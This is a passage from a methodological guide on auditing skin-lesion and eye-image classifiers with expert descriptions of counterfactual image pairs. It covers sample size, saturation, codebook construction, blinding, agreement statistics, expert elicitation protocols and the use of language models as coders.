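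Investigators can avoid the mistake by resampling experts as well as photographs. They draw a new set of each at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the frequency. They do this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method needs more than two experts, because two can give only three combinations: the first expert twice, the second twice, or one of each.

A handful of reports is also weak evidence of an attribute's direction, even under the dermatology audit's rule that one side must lead by more than two to one. If an attribute has no real direction and appears in 10 pairs, chance will produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider about 34% of the time. With 30 pairs, chance will produce the equivalent split, 21 to 9 or wider, only about 4% of the time.

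### Comparing two models

Suppose that experts report pinker skin in 42% of one classifier's pairs and 30% of another's, with 100 pairs each. The difference is 12 points, but its 95% interval is 12 ± 13, so the two classifiers may not differ at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between frequencies p₁ and p₂, the number of pairs needed for each classifier is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

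In this case the number needed is 247. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple it. Using the same photographs for both classifiers reduces the number needed, because some of the variation between photographs cancels out. If the two classifiers' results had a correlation of 0.5 across photographs, about 124 would be enough.

An audit can also involve so many comparisons that some differences appear by chance. Five classifiers form ten pairs, and comparing each pair on the 45 attributes the dermatologists listed for dermatoscope images takes 450 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about 22 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Investigators should name a few comparisons in advance and treat the rest as ideas to check on new images.

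### When to stop looking for new attributes

Nobody knows at the start how rare the remaining attributes are, so investigators often continue until further pairs yield almost no new attributes, a point called saturation. A saturation curve plots the number of different attributes found against the number of pairs described. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. Averaging the curve over many random orders of the same pairs keeps a few unusual early pairs from distorting it.

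Guest, Namey and Chen, in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turn this into a stopping rule for interviews. They count the themes in a first group of interviews, the base, and then the new themes in each later run of interviews:

new information = new themes in the run / themes in the base

Researchers can stop when the new attributes in a run number 5% or less of those found in the first set. In a study of images, for example, the first 40 pairs might yield 25 attributes, the next 20 might add three (12%), and the 20 after that might add one (4%), so the study would stop. But if 20 pairs add one new attribute, the next 100 could add several more. The result also depends on the length of the run, since five consecutive pairs can easily add nothing by luck.

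With the 5% threshold, Guest, Namey and Chen found that six or seven interviews typically captured most themes in a homogeneous group, though as many as 11 or 12 might be needed. Other studies found similar numbers. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* (2026), a study of student placements in aged care homes, the first interview with a family carer produced 22 codes and the fifth produced no new ones. In *Overcoming Challenges in Implementing Condition Monitoring Services* (2026), the last three of 13 expert interviews added no new themes.

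None of these people were describing pairs of images, which show only a few differences each, whereas an interviewee can raise dozens of topics in an hour. The numbers are therefore a rough guide to how many experts to recruit, not how many pairs to show them. They also depend on the experts being alike, so a panel that mixes dermatologists and photographers may need more people.

*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* also describes different definitions of saturation. Saturation can mean that new data hardly change the codebook, or that every code has appeared at least once, which an auditor cannot verify without already knowing all the codes. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* argues that salience (how often or how early people mention something) may be a better guide to sample size, because studies usually aim to find the most important themes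 rather than all of them. Salience suits a study of what a classifier mainly responds to, but it is less suitable for finding shortcuts, since a rare shortcut can still cause serious errors.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of attributes that experts have mentioned only once. If there are 12 of these among 600 mentions, about 12/600, or 2%, of further mentions will be of new attributes. This is because, if each of the 600 mentions were removed in turn, exactly 12 would be new to someone who had read the other 599.

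If experts list three differences per pair, one mention in 50 means a new attribute about every 17 pairs. The 2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 attributes, and the true figure could easily be 1% or 3%. It also doesn't show how many attributes remain unmentioned. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for that number. If six attributes had two mentions each, at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 more would probably remain, most of them rare.

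Several features of an expert study can make these estimates wrong:

- Two experts may describe the same pair. Ink that appears in one pair then gets two mentions, so it no longer counts as a single mention and the estimate comes out too low. Counting each attribute once per photograph avoids this.
- Grouping "skin lines" with "skin grooves" removes single mentions, while keeping every variant of wording creates them. The estimate should use the final codebook.
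- Mentions that experts picked from a menu are less likely to be new, so the free-text stage gives a better estimate.
- False reports add single mentions of attributes that the classifier does not respond to.
- The estimate applies only to further work with the same kinds of images and experts. It says nothing about attributes that these experts cannot see.

### Images that never reach the experts

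A large random sample can still contain very few images of a particular group. If 5% of photographs show dark skin, a sample of 100 pairs will include about five pairs that do. An attribute that differs in a fifth of such pairs has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of differing in none of the five. Investigators can choose 50 photographs of dark skin and 50 of light skin, which makes missing such an attribute very unlikely.

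They then have to weight the results. If experts report the attribute in 20% of the dark-skin pairs and 4% of the light-skin pairs, its frequency in the whole collection is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4%, or about 5%. The unweighted average would be 12%. The same approach works for hospitals, cameras and other image sources, each of which may have its own shortcuts.

Even a large random sample may contain no rare inputs, such as moles beside an adhesive patch, but investigators can seek them out or photograph them for the study. The results will show whether a patch changes the classifier's output, and in which direction, but not how often patches affect the output in ordinary use.

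Quality screens also remove images, and rarely at random. Suppose 30% of photographs show hairy skin and a generator often fails on hair. If 10% of the hairy photographs and 40% of the others pass the screen, only about 10% of the photographs that experts see will show hairy skin. The dermatology audit dropped a photograph for every classifier when one generator failed on it, which makes such losses more likely.

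Investigators should report how many images the screen removed and compare the removed images with the rest by skin tone, hair, source and classifier score. If the screen removed almost all the images from a group, experts can look at real high- and low-scoring images from that group, which may reveal an attribute worth testing.

The generator is also a sample of one, since training it again could produce different alterations. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by comparing images from independently retrained generators. The same attributes varied in each generator's images, so they used one generator for each classifier and image set.

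### One feature with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the choice of examples can completely change what a feature appears to mean. They studied BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. For a given position in the list, they collected the sentences with the highest values and asked annotators what those sentences had in common. They did this separately for each of four collections of text.

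*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per position across four collections of sentences. For one position, three of the collections supported confident but incompatible descriptions. Someone who had used only one collection would have had a clear description and no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used random directions, which combine the numbers in arbitrary proportions. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, 80% of those for real positions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The study covered only 25 positions and 33 random directions and published no confidence intervals, so the true rates for positions and random directions could differ moderately. The gap between them and 14% is much too large to be chance, so the annotators were not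 simply imagining patterns. The top sentences for a position did resemble one another, but this was not evidence that the model used that position for a single concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to how narrow each text collection is. Narrow collections could easily cause the same problem with medical images. If every high-scoring image from one hospital contains a ruler, experts may describe a feature as a "ruler detector", while images from another hospital would suggest that it responds to dark pigment. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets.

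Later work has found related problems in sparse autoencoders. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 for interpretability, yet none responded to newly written text that fitted its description. The way the new text began may explain three of these failures. *DECODE* (2026) discusses feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature instead. Someone who looks only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly will not see these exceptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) adds that one description may fit many features, so even an accurate description may not identify the feature it came from.

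Experiments that change a model's internal activity can have the same problem. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that some of these interventions can produce illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion was so broad that it would reject good explanations, and that the practical examples resulted from how the earlier team trained and evaluated its method.

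The choice of data also matters for interventions, as *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* points out. Suppose that adding hair lowers a classifier's score by 0.1 in 80 dermatoscope images and raises it by 0.2 in 20 ordinary photographs. The average change is −0.04, which suggests that hair pushes the output weakly towards "benign". A collection with the opposite mix would suggest that hair pushes it towards "malignant". Reporting each kind of image separately avoids both mistakes.

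### How many experts studies use

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. The number of evaluators ranged from 1 to 118, with a median of 10 and a mean of 16.9. Thirty-three of the studies had 10 or fewer clinicians. Only the study with 118 participants calculated in advance how many it needed, and those participants were not experts.

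The review rates any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and any with 10 to 19 as having at least a moderate risk. Ud Din and colleagues call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They took the first from research on questionnaire design, which suggests that at least 10 experts are needed for a stable measure of consensus. They also drew on the finding that interviews reach saturation at about 12 people.

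These numbers are not a target for studies of what a model responds to. Most of the 51 studies measured whether clinicians understood or trusted an explanation, or made better decisions with it. Studies about clinicians need enough of them to represent their profession. In an audit, clinicians help to measure the model. Two who reliably see the same differences may be enough for common attributes. The review's rule would rate the dermatology audit as high risk no matter how many pairs its two dermatologists had described.

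### Spending ten hours of expert time

Suppose an auditor can pay for ten hours of dermatologists' time and each description takes a minute and a half, as in the dermatology audit. That is enough for 400 descriptions. The table compares five ways to divide them. The middle columns give the chance of missing an attribute that differs in 3% of pairs, and the last column gives the 95% margin of error for an attribute that experts report in 40% of pairs. The calculation again assumes a correlation of 0.6 between experts and a standard deviation of 10 points in their individual frequencies.

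| Plan | Missed, if every expert notices it 30% of the time | Missed, if 3 experts in 10 always notice it and the rest never do | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 400 pairs | 3% | 70% | ±20 points |
| 2 experts, the same 200 pairs | 5% | 49% | ±15 points |
| 4 experts, the same 100 pairs | 10% | 28% | ±13 points |
| 8 experts, the same 50 pairs | 24% | 26% | ±13 points |
| 8 experts, 50 different pairs each | 3% | 12% | ±8 points |

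The last plan does at least as well as the others in every column, because it combines many pairs with many experts. But no two experts describe the same pair, so the auditor cannot measure their agreement or tell a careless expert from an unusual batch of images. A sensible compromise is for each of the eight experts to describe 10 shared pairs mixed in with 40 of their own, which still covers 330 different pairs.

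Extra experts also need training. If each of the eight spends half an hour on practice items, only six hours remain in total, enough for 30 pairs each. The margin of error is then about ±9 points, still smaller than in the plans with shared pairs. The chance of missing the rare attribute rises to 11% or 20%, depending on how experts notice it.

Some research on crowd ratings seems to support having many people judge each item instead. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between models with the total number of ratings fixed. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. However, the raters were judging matters such as whether a comment was offensive, which is usually more a matter of opinion than whether one mole is darker than another. Extra raters also helped most on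 measures that compared the whole range of opinion. For judging accuracy on the toxicity comments, the adequate design with the fewest ratings in the paper's later simulations used only one rating per comment.

The choice of experts matters as well as their number. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image labelling, simulated groups of 2 to 18 annotators. Consensus improved quickly, then levelled off at about six to eight annotators, but it was noticeably lower when the group contained two sizeable subgroups with different labelling conventions. Such a division can help an auditor who is looking for unknown attributes. A dermoscopy specialist and a general dermatologist may agree less than two specialists would, but they are less likely to overlook the same things.

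## Combining the comments into one account of the model

Two dermatologists who each describe 100 counterfactual pairs will write several hundred remarks, such as "skin lines more prominent" or "rosier tint in B". Investigators can turn these into statements about a classifier in six steps:

1. Build a codebook from a sample of the remarks.
2. Merge terms that mean the same thing.
3. Have two people independently assign every remark to an attribute in the codebook.
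4. Count how often the experts named each attribute.
5. Match the remarks to the classifier's scores to find each attribute's direction.
6. Report the uncertainty.

The directions should come late, because someone who already knows them can change the result by choosing which terms to merge.

### Writing the codebook

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in detail, although its material was a discussion among four medical students about a teaching tool. Three coders separately read the transcript and wrote codes (short labels for what a passage is about), then met to compare them. Where they differed, they chose one of the existing codes, wrote a new one that covered both ideas, or kept both. They ended with 49 codes, each with a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and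 an example from the transcript.

An entry in a codebook for mole photographs could read:

> **Pinker tint.** An even pink cast over most of the picture. *Include:* "rosier", "pink all over". *Exclude:* redness only in the mole or its rim (see "redness"). *Example:* "B looks pinker everywhere."

Coders have to edit some remarks before coding them. "Darker and hairier" contains two attributes, so the coder has to split it. "A is lighter" and "B is darker" are the same observation, so a coder who files the first under "darker pigmentation" has to change the letter from A to B. Otherwise, the remark counts as evidence for the opposite direction. If the coders redefine an attribute halfway through, they need to recheck the remarks they have already coded.

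### Merging too much or too little

Suppose that one expert describes 100 pairs for one classifier and makes the following remarks, each about a different pair. The counts are invented.

| Remark | Stronger in the "malignant" image | Stronger in the "benign" image |
|---|---|---|
| "Whole picture pinker" | 14 | 2 |
| "Rosier tint" | 12 | 3 |
| "Redness around the mole" | 5 | 16 |
| "Small red vessels" | 3 | 12 |

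If the coder keeps all four separate, none has more than 21 reports, and "more hair", with 25, ranks above them all. But "whole picture pinker" and "rosier tint" surely describe the same thing. Merging them gives 31 reports, 26 of them in the "malignant" image, and puts a pink tint at the top of the list.

A coder who merges all four into "red or pink skin" gets 67 reports, divided 34 to 33. Merging them hides a distinction in the remarks, which suggest that a tint raises the score and local redness lowers it. The coder would instead conclude that the classifier responds to redness more than to anything else, but in no consistent direction.

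A practical rule is to merge two terms if the same change to a photograph would test both. Shifting the colour of the whole picture would test both "pinker" and "rosier", but testing "redness around the mole" would require changing only the skin near the mole. Some cases will remain doubtful, and keeping the original wording beside each code lets anyone who disagrees with a merger undo it and recount.

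### Hiding the model from the coder

Whoever merges and codes the remarks should not know which model they concern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random coding errors from systematic ones, which consistently go in the same direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that a language model that codes 95% of texts correctly can still bias a result badly if its errors are related to what the researchers are studying. The same is true of a human coder.

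For example, suppose that experts make 100 remarks about each of two classifiers, and that 20 in each set describe a pink tint. The coder expects only the first classifier to respond to pinkness. Some remarks are ambiguous, such as "warmer" or "less pale". The coder wrongly counts five of these as pinkness for the first classifier and wrongly leaves out five for the second, so the totals become 25 and 15. The coder judged 95% of the remarks correctly but still created a difference of ten percentage points where there was none. A coder who did not know which classifier each remark described would probably have made as many mistakes, but would have had no reason to make them in opposite directions.

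This kind of blinding takes almost no effort. The investigators can export the remarks without the names of the classifiers or the experts, shuffle them, and attach the scores only after the coders have finished. A coder who cannot tell what "warmer" means can look at the pair, as long as the scores stay hidden. A coder can learn nothing from the letters A and B if the software has randomised them.

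### Counting reports and attaching a direction

DeGrave and colleagues score each attribute with a simple average. Let s(e, c, a, d, i) be 1 if expert e noted, for classifier c, that attribute a differed in direction d in pair i, and 0 otherwise. The score is the mean over all experts E and all pairs I:

S(c, a, d) = (1 / (|E| · |I|)) Σₑ Σᵢ s(e, c, a, d, i)

The researchers combined "only in the malignant image" with "stronger in the malignant image", did the same for the benign side, and left "simply different" without a direction. A direction predominates if its score is more than twice the score of the other, and otherwise neither does. (A figure caption in the preprint has "at least twice", which would matter only for an exact ratio of two to one.)

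Suppose that two experts describe 100 pairs. They note pinker skin in the "malignant" image 30 and 26 times, and in the "benign" image 8 and 10 times:

S(malignant) = (30 + 26) / 200 = 0.28

S(benign) = (8 + 10) / 200 = 0.09

Since 0.28 is more than twice 0.09, the direction is labelled "malignant". The researchers chose the factor of two to avoid emphasising small differences, but it creates a sharp cutoff. With scores of 0.18 and 0.09, the label would be "neither", and one more report would change it. Publishing both scores is better than publishing the label alone.

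The label is also uncertain, because the attribute could have passed the two-to-one rule by luck. Of the 74 reports in this example, 56 (76%) are on the malignant side, and the rule requires more than 67%. Even if all 74 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 66% to 85%, and the overlap between the two experts makes the real interval wider. There is still good evidence that most reports are on the malignant side.

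The 18 reports on the benign side also help estimate how many of the 56 "malignant" reports are careless. They may come from photographs in which pinkness lowers the score, or they may be mistakes. The experts did not know which image had scored higher, so careless reports should fall about equally on both sides. This suggests no more than about 18 of the 56 "malignant" reports are careless. This reasoning fails if experts tend to add "pinker" to whichever image already looks more like a melanoma to them.

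### Why frequency is not effect size

A score of 0.28 means that experts noted the attribute in 28% of their annotations. The score does not measure how much the attribute affects the classifier's output, so an attribute with a score of 0.28 does not necessarily matter more than one with a score of 0.14.

In the dermatology audit, the dermatologists noted pinker skin most often for SIIM-ISIC, but the colour test changed DeepDerm's scores the most. Someone who ranked the classifiers by how often the dermatologists noted this would have picked the wrong one as the most sensitive to colour.

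Frequency also reflects how many photographs have the attribute and how easily experts notice it. DeGrave and colleagues mention that a change may be hard to see but have a large effect on the output.

If the classifier is highly sensitive to an attribute, that attribute could appear less often in the comments. Training discourages the generator from changing an image more than necessary. If a faint pink tint is enough to move the score across the threshold, the generator may add only that, and a dermatologist could easily miss it. A less sensitive classifier might require a stronger, more visible tint. To measure the size of an effect, someone has to change the attribute by a known amount and record the score.

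### Kappa and rare attributes

An account should state how well the experts agreed about the images and how well the coders agreed about the remarks. Kappa can measure both kinds of agreement.

Suppose that two experts look at 100 pairs and either name hair or do not:

| | Expert 2 names hair | Expert 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 names hair** | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| **Expert 1 does not** | 4 | 80 | 84 |
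| **Total** | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pairs. But both usually leave hair out, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. If their answers were unrelated, both would name hair in 0.16 × 0.14 of the pairs and neither would in 0.84 × 0.86, which adds up to about 0.745. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

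Many researchers call a kappa above about 0.6 "substantial" agreement, but kappa depends heavily on how common the attribute is. In each row of the next table, the experts disagree about ten pairs (six one way and four the other), and only the frequency of the attribute changes. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of pairs in which an expert names the attribute, averaged across the experts.

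| Both name it | Neither names it | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Kappa falls as the attribute becomes rarer, while AC1 rises. Some researchers can miss a real problem because they treat a low kappa for a rare attribute as a quirk of the statistic and rely on AC1. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) compared two human analysts with an expert panel's coding of a group discussion. On average, each code applied to only 7.8% of the passages. The analysts agreed with the panel on 92.7% of decisions, with an AC1 of 0.92 and a kappa of only 0.34, but they found only about a third of the places where the panel applied a code. Kappa is therefore more useful than AC1 for detecting this problem in an audit for rare shortcuts.

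The four counts for hair also give the Jaccard index, a measure of agreement that leaves out pairs in which neither expert named the attribute. At least one expert named hair in 20 pairs, and both did in 10 of those, so the index is 0.5.

*Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* argues that an agreement statistic calculated only within the team that wrote the codebook risks creating an illusion of rigour. The team members have spent hours discussing what each code means, and the written definitions may leave out some of what they said. A better test is to have someone who was not at those discussions use the codebook to code a hundred remarks.

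### Any expert, every expert or an average

When experts disagree about a pair, the investigators can count an attribute if any expert named it, if all of them did, or in proportion to the number who did. In the hair example, these rules give frequencies of 20%, 10% and 15%.

The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose that each expert notices a certain real change 30% of the time, and falsely reports it in 5% of pairs where it is absent. If the experts' answers are independent, the rules perform as follows:

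| Rule | Real change counted | False report counted |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two experts | 51% | 10% |
| Both of two experts | 9% | 0.3% |
| Any of eight experts | 94% | 34% |
| At least two of eight experts | 74% | 6% |
| Average, for any number of experts | 30% | 5% |

Counting everything that any expert reports works well with two experts but badly with eight, because false reports accumulate. Requiring all the experts to agree misses most of the faint changes. With a larger panel, requiring two independent reports is a good compromise.

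The average, which DeGrave and colleagues used, suits comparisons between studies because its expected value stays the same when the panel grows. An auditor can use more than one rule, taking the average for frequencies, requiring two independent reports for the main findings, and separately listing everything that only one expert named as candidates for testing. *The Patients' Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection*, which analyses patients' accounts of a bowel infection, similarly averages the codings of two language models to obtain frequencies but keeps them separate to measure reliability.

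A report that several people make deserves more trust than one that only one person makes, but it can still be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), five language models and three people applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Human coders also assigned a code 12% of the time when only one model had assigned it, and 63% of the time when all five had. But 32% of the codes that people assigned were not assigned by any model, so keeping only the codes that the models agreed on would have lost much of what people found.

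People can also agree because they share a habit. The human coders in that study agreed reasonably well on when a message was about planning an entire lesson. An independent expert then judged the disputed cases without knowing who had coded them, and supported the code in 56% of the cases where a model had applied it and 32% of those where a person had. These percentages are rough, because there was only one expert and typically about 18 disputed cases per code. In an audit, two dermatologists who both disregard lighting could likewise agree that nothing has changed in a pair that differs only by a pink tint.

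### Discussion after independent answers

Researchers have developed several procedures for combining expert opinions. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can revise their answers over several rounds without meeting. In a nominal group, the experts meet, write down their ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and vote privately.

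The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines features of both. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. A diverse group of experts study the problem independently, and each gives a private first estimate. They see one another's estimates without names and discuss them with a facilitator. Each then gives a second anonymous estimate, and the facilitator combines these. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes the protocol as a modified Delphi procedure.

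Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they first answer independently. If the most senior of six dermatologists says "smoother skin" aloud and the other five nod, that may be only one observation, rather than the six there would be if each had written it separately. In discussion, people sometimes accept a doubtful code in return for having one of their own accepted. Independent answers also record what only one expert noticed, before the others can argue them out of it.

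Discussion adds information that counting comments cannot. Two dermatologists may discover that they use "patchy" and "uneven pigmentation" to mean the same thing. One expert can point out a faint change that the others see once they know where to look, and someone who has mixed up A and B can correct the mistake.

For an audit, this suggests counting only the descriptions experts give independently before any discussion, and using discussion for matters that need argument, such as the boundaries between codes and the possible reasons for an attribute's effect, which Lang and colleagues' panel discussed. If the investigators also want a group answer about particular pairs, they can ask each expert for a second private description after the discussion and report both rounds.

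*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions, including IDEA, a modified Delphi and Cooke's classical method. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. An audit already has such questions in its sham pairs and positive controls. However, an expert who spots 16 of 20 planted changes could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so weights based on that few controls would be mostly noise. Equal weights are safer unless an expert clearly fails the controls.

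### Language models as coders

A language model could apply the codebook to the remarks, or act as one of the two coders. Recent studies have tested models as coders mostly on interviews, discussions and messages rather than remarks about images. Letting a model write the descriptions itself carries different risks.

*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, a review, found that language models' agreement with human coders ranged from 36% to 99%. In one of the studies it covers, ChatGPT-4 reached over 80% for descriptive themes such as "personal experience", but only about 30% for themes that called for cultural and emotional interpretation. A remark like "more hair in B" is closer to the descriptive kind, so there is some reason for optimism about using language models to code such remarks.

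Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) compared coding of audio transcripts by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with manual coding (*Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*). After adjusting the prompts and settings, they obtained kappas above 0.6 for three themes and moderate agreement for a fourth.

How well a language model codes text depends heavily on its instructions. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 code 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.36 to 0.43 with their initial prompt and 0.49 to 0.61 after they refined it on other interviews. Asking the model to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the refined prompt but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the initial one, so extra reasoning evidently does not make up for vague definitions.

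Models seem better at applying a codebook than at writing one. DeRegnaucourt and colleagues gave GPT-4o their 49 codes and obtained 96% agreement and a mean kappa of 0.71. Most of that agreement was that a code did not apply. GPT-4o found 94 (77%) of the 122 code assignments that people had made and added 57 others. When it wrote its own codes, two human raters judged 42% of them "not reasonable", and it missed 21 of the 49 human codes. One recurring error was treating a student's suggestion as something that had happened. A coding model might similarly take "I expected more hair in B, but it looks the same" as a report of more hair in B.

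Low agreement with people does not always mean that the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues' human coders had an average Jaccard index of 0.52 with one another but 0.30 with the models. Even so, when the independent expert compared human and model codings blind, they preferred the human coding in only 51.5% of the cases where they had a preference. The choice of model made a bigger difference. In such cases, the expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders 59% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. The interval for Opus includes 50%, so it may be no better than the people. Auditors can use the same test by asking a dermatologist to judge a sample of disputed codings without knowing which came from the model.

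Coding remarks with several models helps to find the ambiguous ones. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models that could not see one another's work assigned identical codes to 445 of 756 student answers (59%). As the paper acknowledges, agreement among models establishes reliability but not validity. Disagreements among models may be more informative. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between experts also fell, from 93% to 60%, on texts the models coded differently. Such texts are probably hard for anyone to code. In an audit, the investigators can ask the dermatologist who wrote an ambiguous remark what it meant.

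Researchers should also check the model on remarks that nobody used to refine its instructions. *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework* uses one sample of 200 hospital reviews to test the human coders and a separate 200 to test the model. The model should receive the same blinded text as a human coder, without the classifier's name or score.

Using a model to sort remarks saves little work in a study of the usual size. At three remarks per pair, the free-text stage of the dermatology audit would have produced about 600 remarks, which a person could sort in a day or two. A model is worth using when there are thousands of remarks, or as an inexpensive second coder.

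### A template for the final account

The investigators can fill in a form like this one for each attribute. The example builds on the invented figures for pinker skin, and its confidence intervals are based on an assumed correlation of 0.6 between the two experts' answers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Statement | On these images, versions with pinker skin usually received the higher score from Classifier X. |
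| Model and images | Classifier X, version 2; counterfactual pairs from 100 dermatoscope photographs, nearly all of light skin |
| Experts | Two dermatologists from outside the team, who did not know the classifier or the scores |
| Definition | An even pink or rosy cast over most of the picture, excluding redness confined to the mole or its rim |
| Terms merged | "Pinker", "rosier tint", "pink all over" |
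| Coding | Two coders, working separately and without the scores; the codebook was final before anyone attached directions |
| Frequency | Stronger in the "malignant" image in 28% of annotations (95% interval 20% to 36%) and in the "benign" image in 9% (4% to 14%), for these two experts |
| Direction | Towards "malignant", in 56 of 74 reports |
| Agreement between experts | Both named it in 28 pairs, one of them in 18 and neither in 54; kappa 0.61 |
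| Sham pairs | Named in 6% of annotations, giving a corrected rate of 33% for both directions together |
| Size of the effect | Not measured |
| Other explanations | The generator may have changed the tint along with something else |

The full account should also list the attributes that only one expert named, the changes that experts saw but could not describe, and any remarks that the coders could not assign to a category.

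## How experts' assumptions distort what they report

Experts trained in the same specialty tend to share assumptions, which can distort their descriptions even when the experts agree. Some assumptions affect what an expert notices in a pair of images. Others affect which attributes a panel later chooses to discuss and how it tries to explain them.

### Reading diagnostic criteria into the model

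Many dermatological terms for visible features also imply a cause. "Regression" means that the immune system has destroyed part of a lesion, but the dermatologist sees only a pale or structureless area. If an expert writes "regression", a reader may conclude that the classifier recognises signs of an immune response, when it might respond to any pale patch.

The dermatology audit has a possible example. One attribute that set ModelDerm apart on dermatoscope images was a "strawberry pattern", which dermatologists associate with actinic keratoses (premalignant patches of skin) on the face. DeGrave and colleagues also use the term to interpret the redness in the "malignant" version of one photograph. ModelDerm may have learned this pattern, or it may respond to any redness, but the medical term makes the first explanation sound established.

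Familiar signs can also draw an expert's attention when they are irrelevant. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists and people without medical training glimpsed a chest X-ray before an unrelated visual task. If the X-ray showed a nodule (a small lump) in one lung, the radiologists' attention shifted to that side, but the untrained viewers' attention did not. Normal X-rays did not draw the radiologists towards the right lung, where nodules are about one and a half times as common as in the left, so the visible sign seems to have mattered more than general knowledge. However, upside-down X-rays shifted attention the opposite way, which complicates the result. The effect may also matter less in an audit, where an expert has over a minute to recover from a distraction.

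An expert who infers signs from a general impression tends to report them in whichever image looks more like a melanoma. Sham pairs can reveal this. Suppose an expert wrongly reports an irregular border in 30 sham pairs, and in 24 of them reports it in the image they also picked as more likely to be a melanoma. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 times.

Investigators can reduce the problem by asking experts to describe a feature's appearance before naming it, as in "pale area, possibly regression", and by asking about diagnosis last. Experts can also report features outside their own criteria. The audit's dermatologists often noted hair, skin grooves and a pink tint, although the researchers found no dermatological literature establishing these as commonly used signs.

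### Assuming the direction

Experts who know how an attribute relates to a disease may assume that a model uses it in the same way. This happened with one of the classifiers Lang and colleagues studied, which used photographs of the front of the eye to identify diabetic patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. The label came from HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

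One attribute was the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea. The clinicians first saw it without knowing whether it raised or lowered the score. They noted that the ring becomes more common with age, and that blood sugar control is likely to get worse with age. By that reasoning, a thicker ring should have raised the score, but it lowered the score.

The clinicians were right about age, since a thicker ring also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was over 60. But they wrongly assumed that older patients in this dataset had worse blood sugar. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme in Los Angeles that referred patients with more serious diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier. Researchers who had worked with the dataset helped find this explanation, and the team checked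 it by plotting HbA1c and rates of eye disease against age. The plots support the claim about the patients but don't prove that the classifier uses the ring to predict age.

The wrong expectation did no harm here because the direction came from the classifier's scores. If experts state the direction themselves, their assumptions can enter the results. A warning sign would be a list in which every attribute pushes every classifier's output the way a textbook would suggest. Real classifiers are less consistent than that, as ModelDerm's reversed response to dark pigment illustrates. Investigators should always calculate the direction from the scores, and can ask experts for a separate written prediction to find where the model differs from medical knowledge.

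### Discarding the implausible

Experts chose 15 of the 42 attributes for Lang's panel to discuss. They considered whether each attribute's change was easy to see, whether another attribute already showed something similar, and whether the change looked realistic, including whether it was physiologically plausible.

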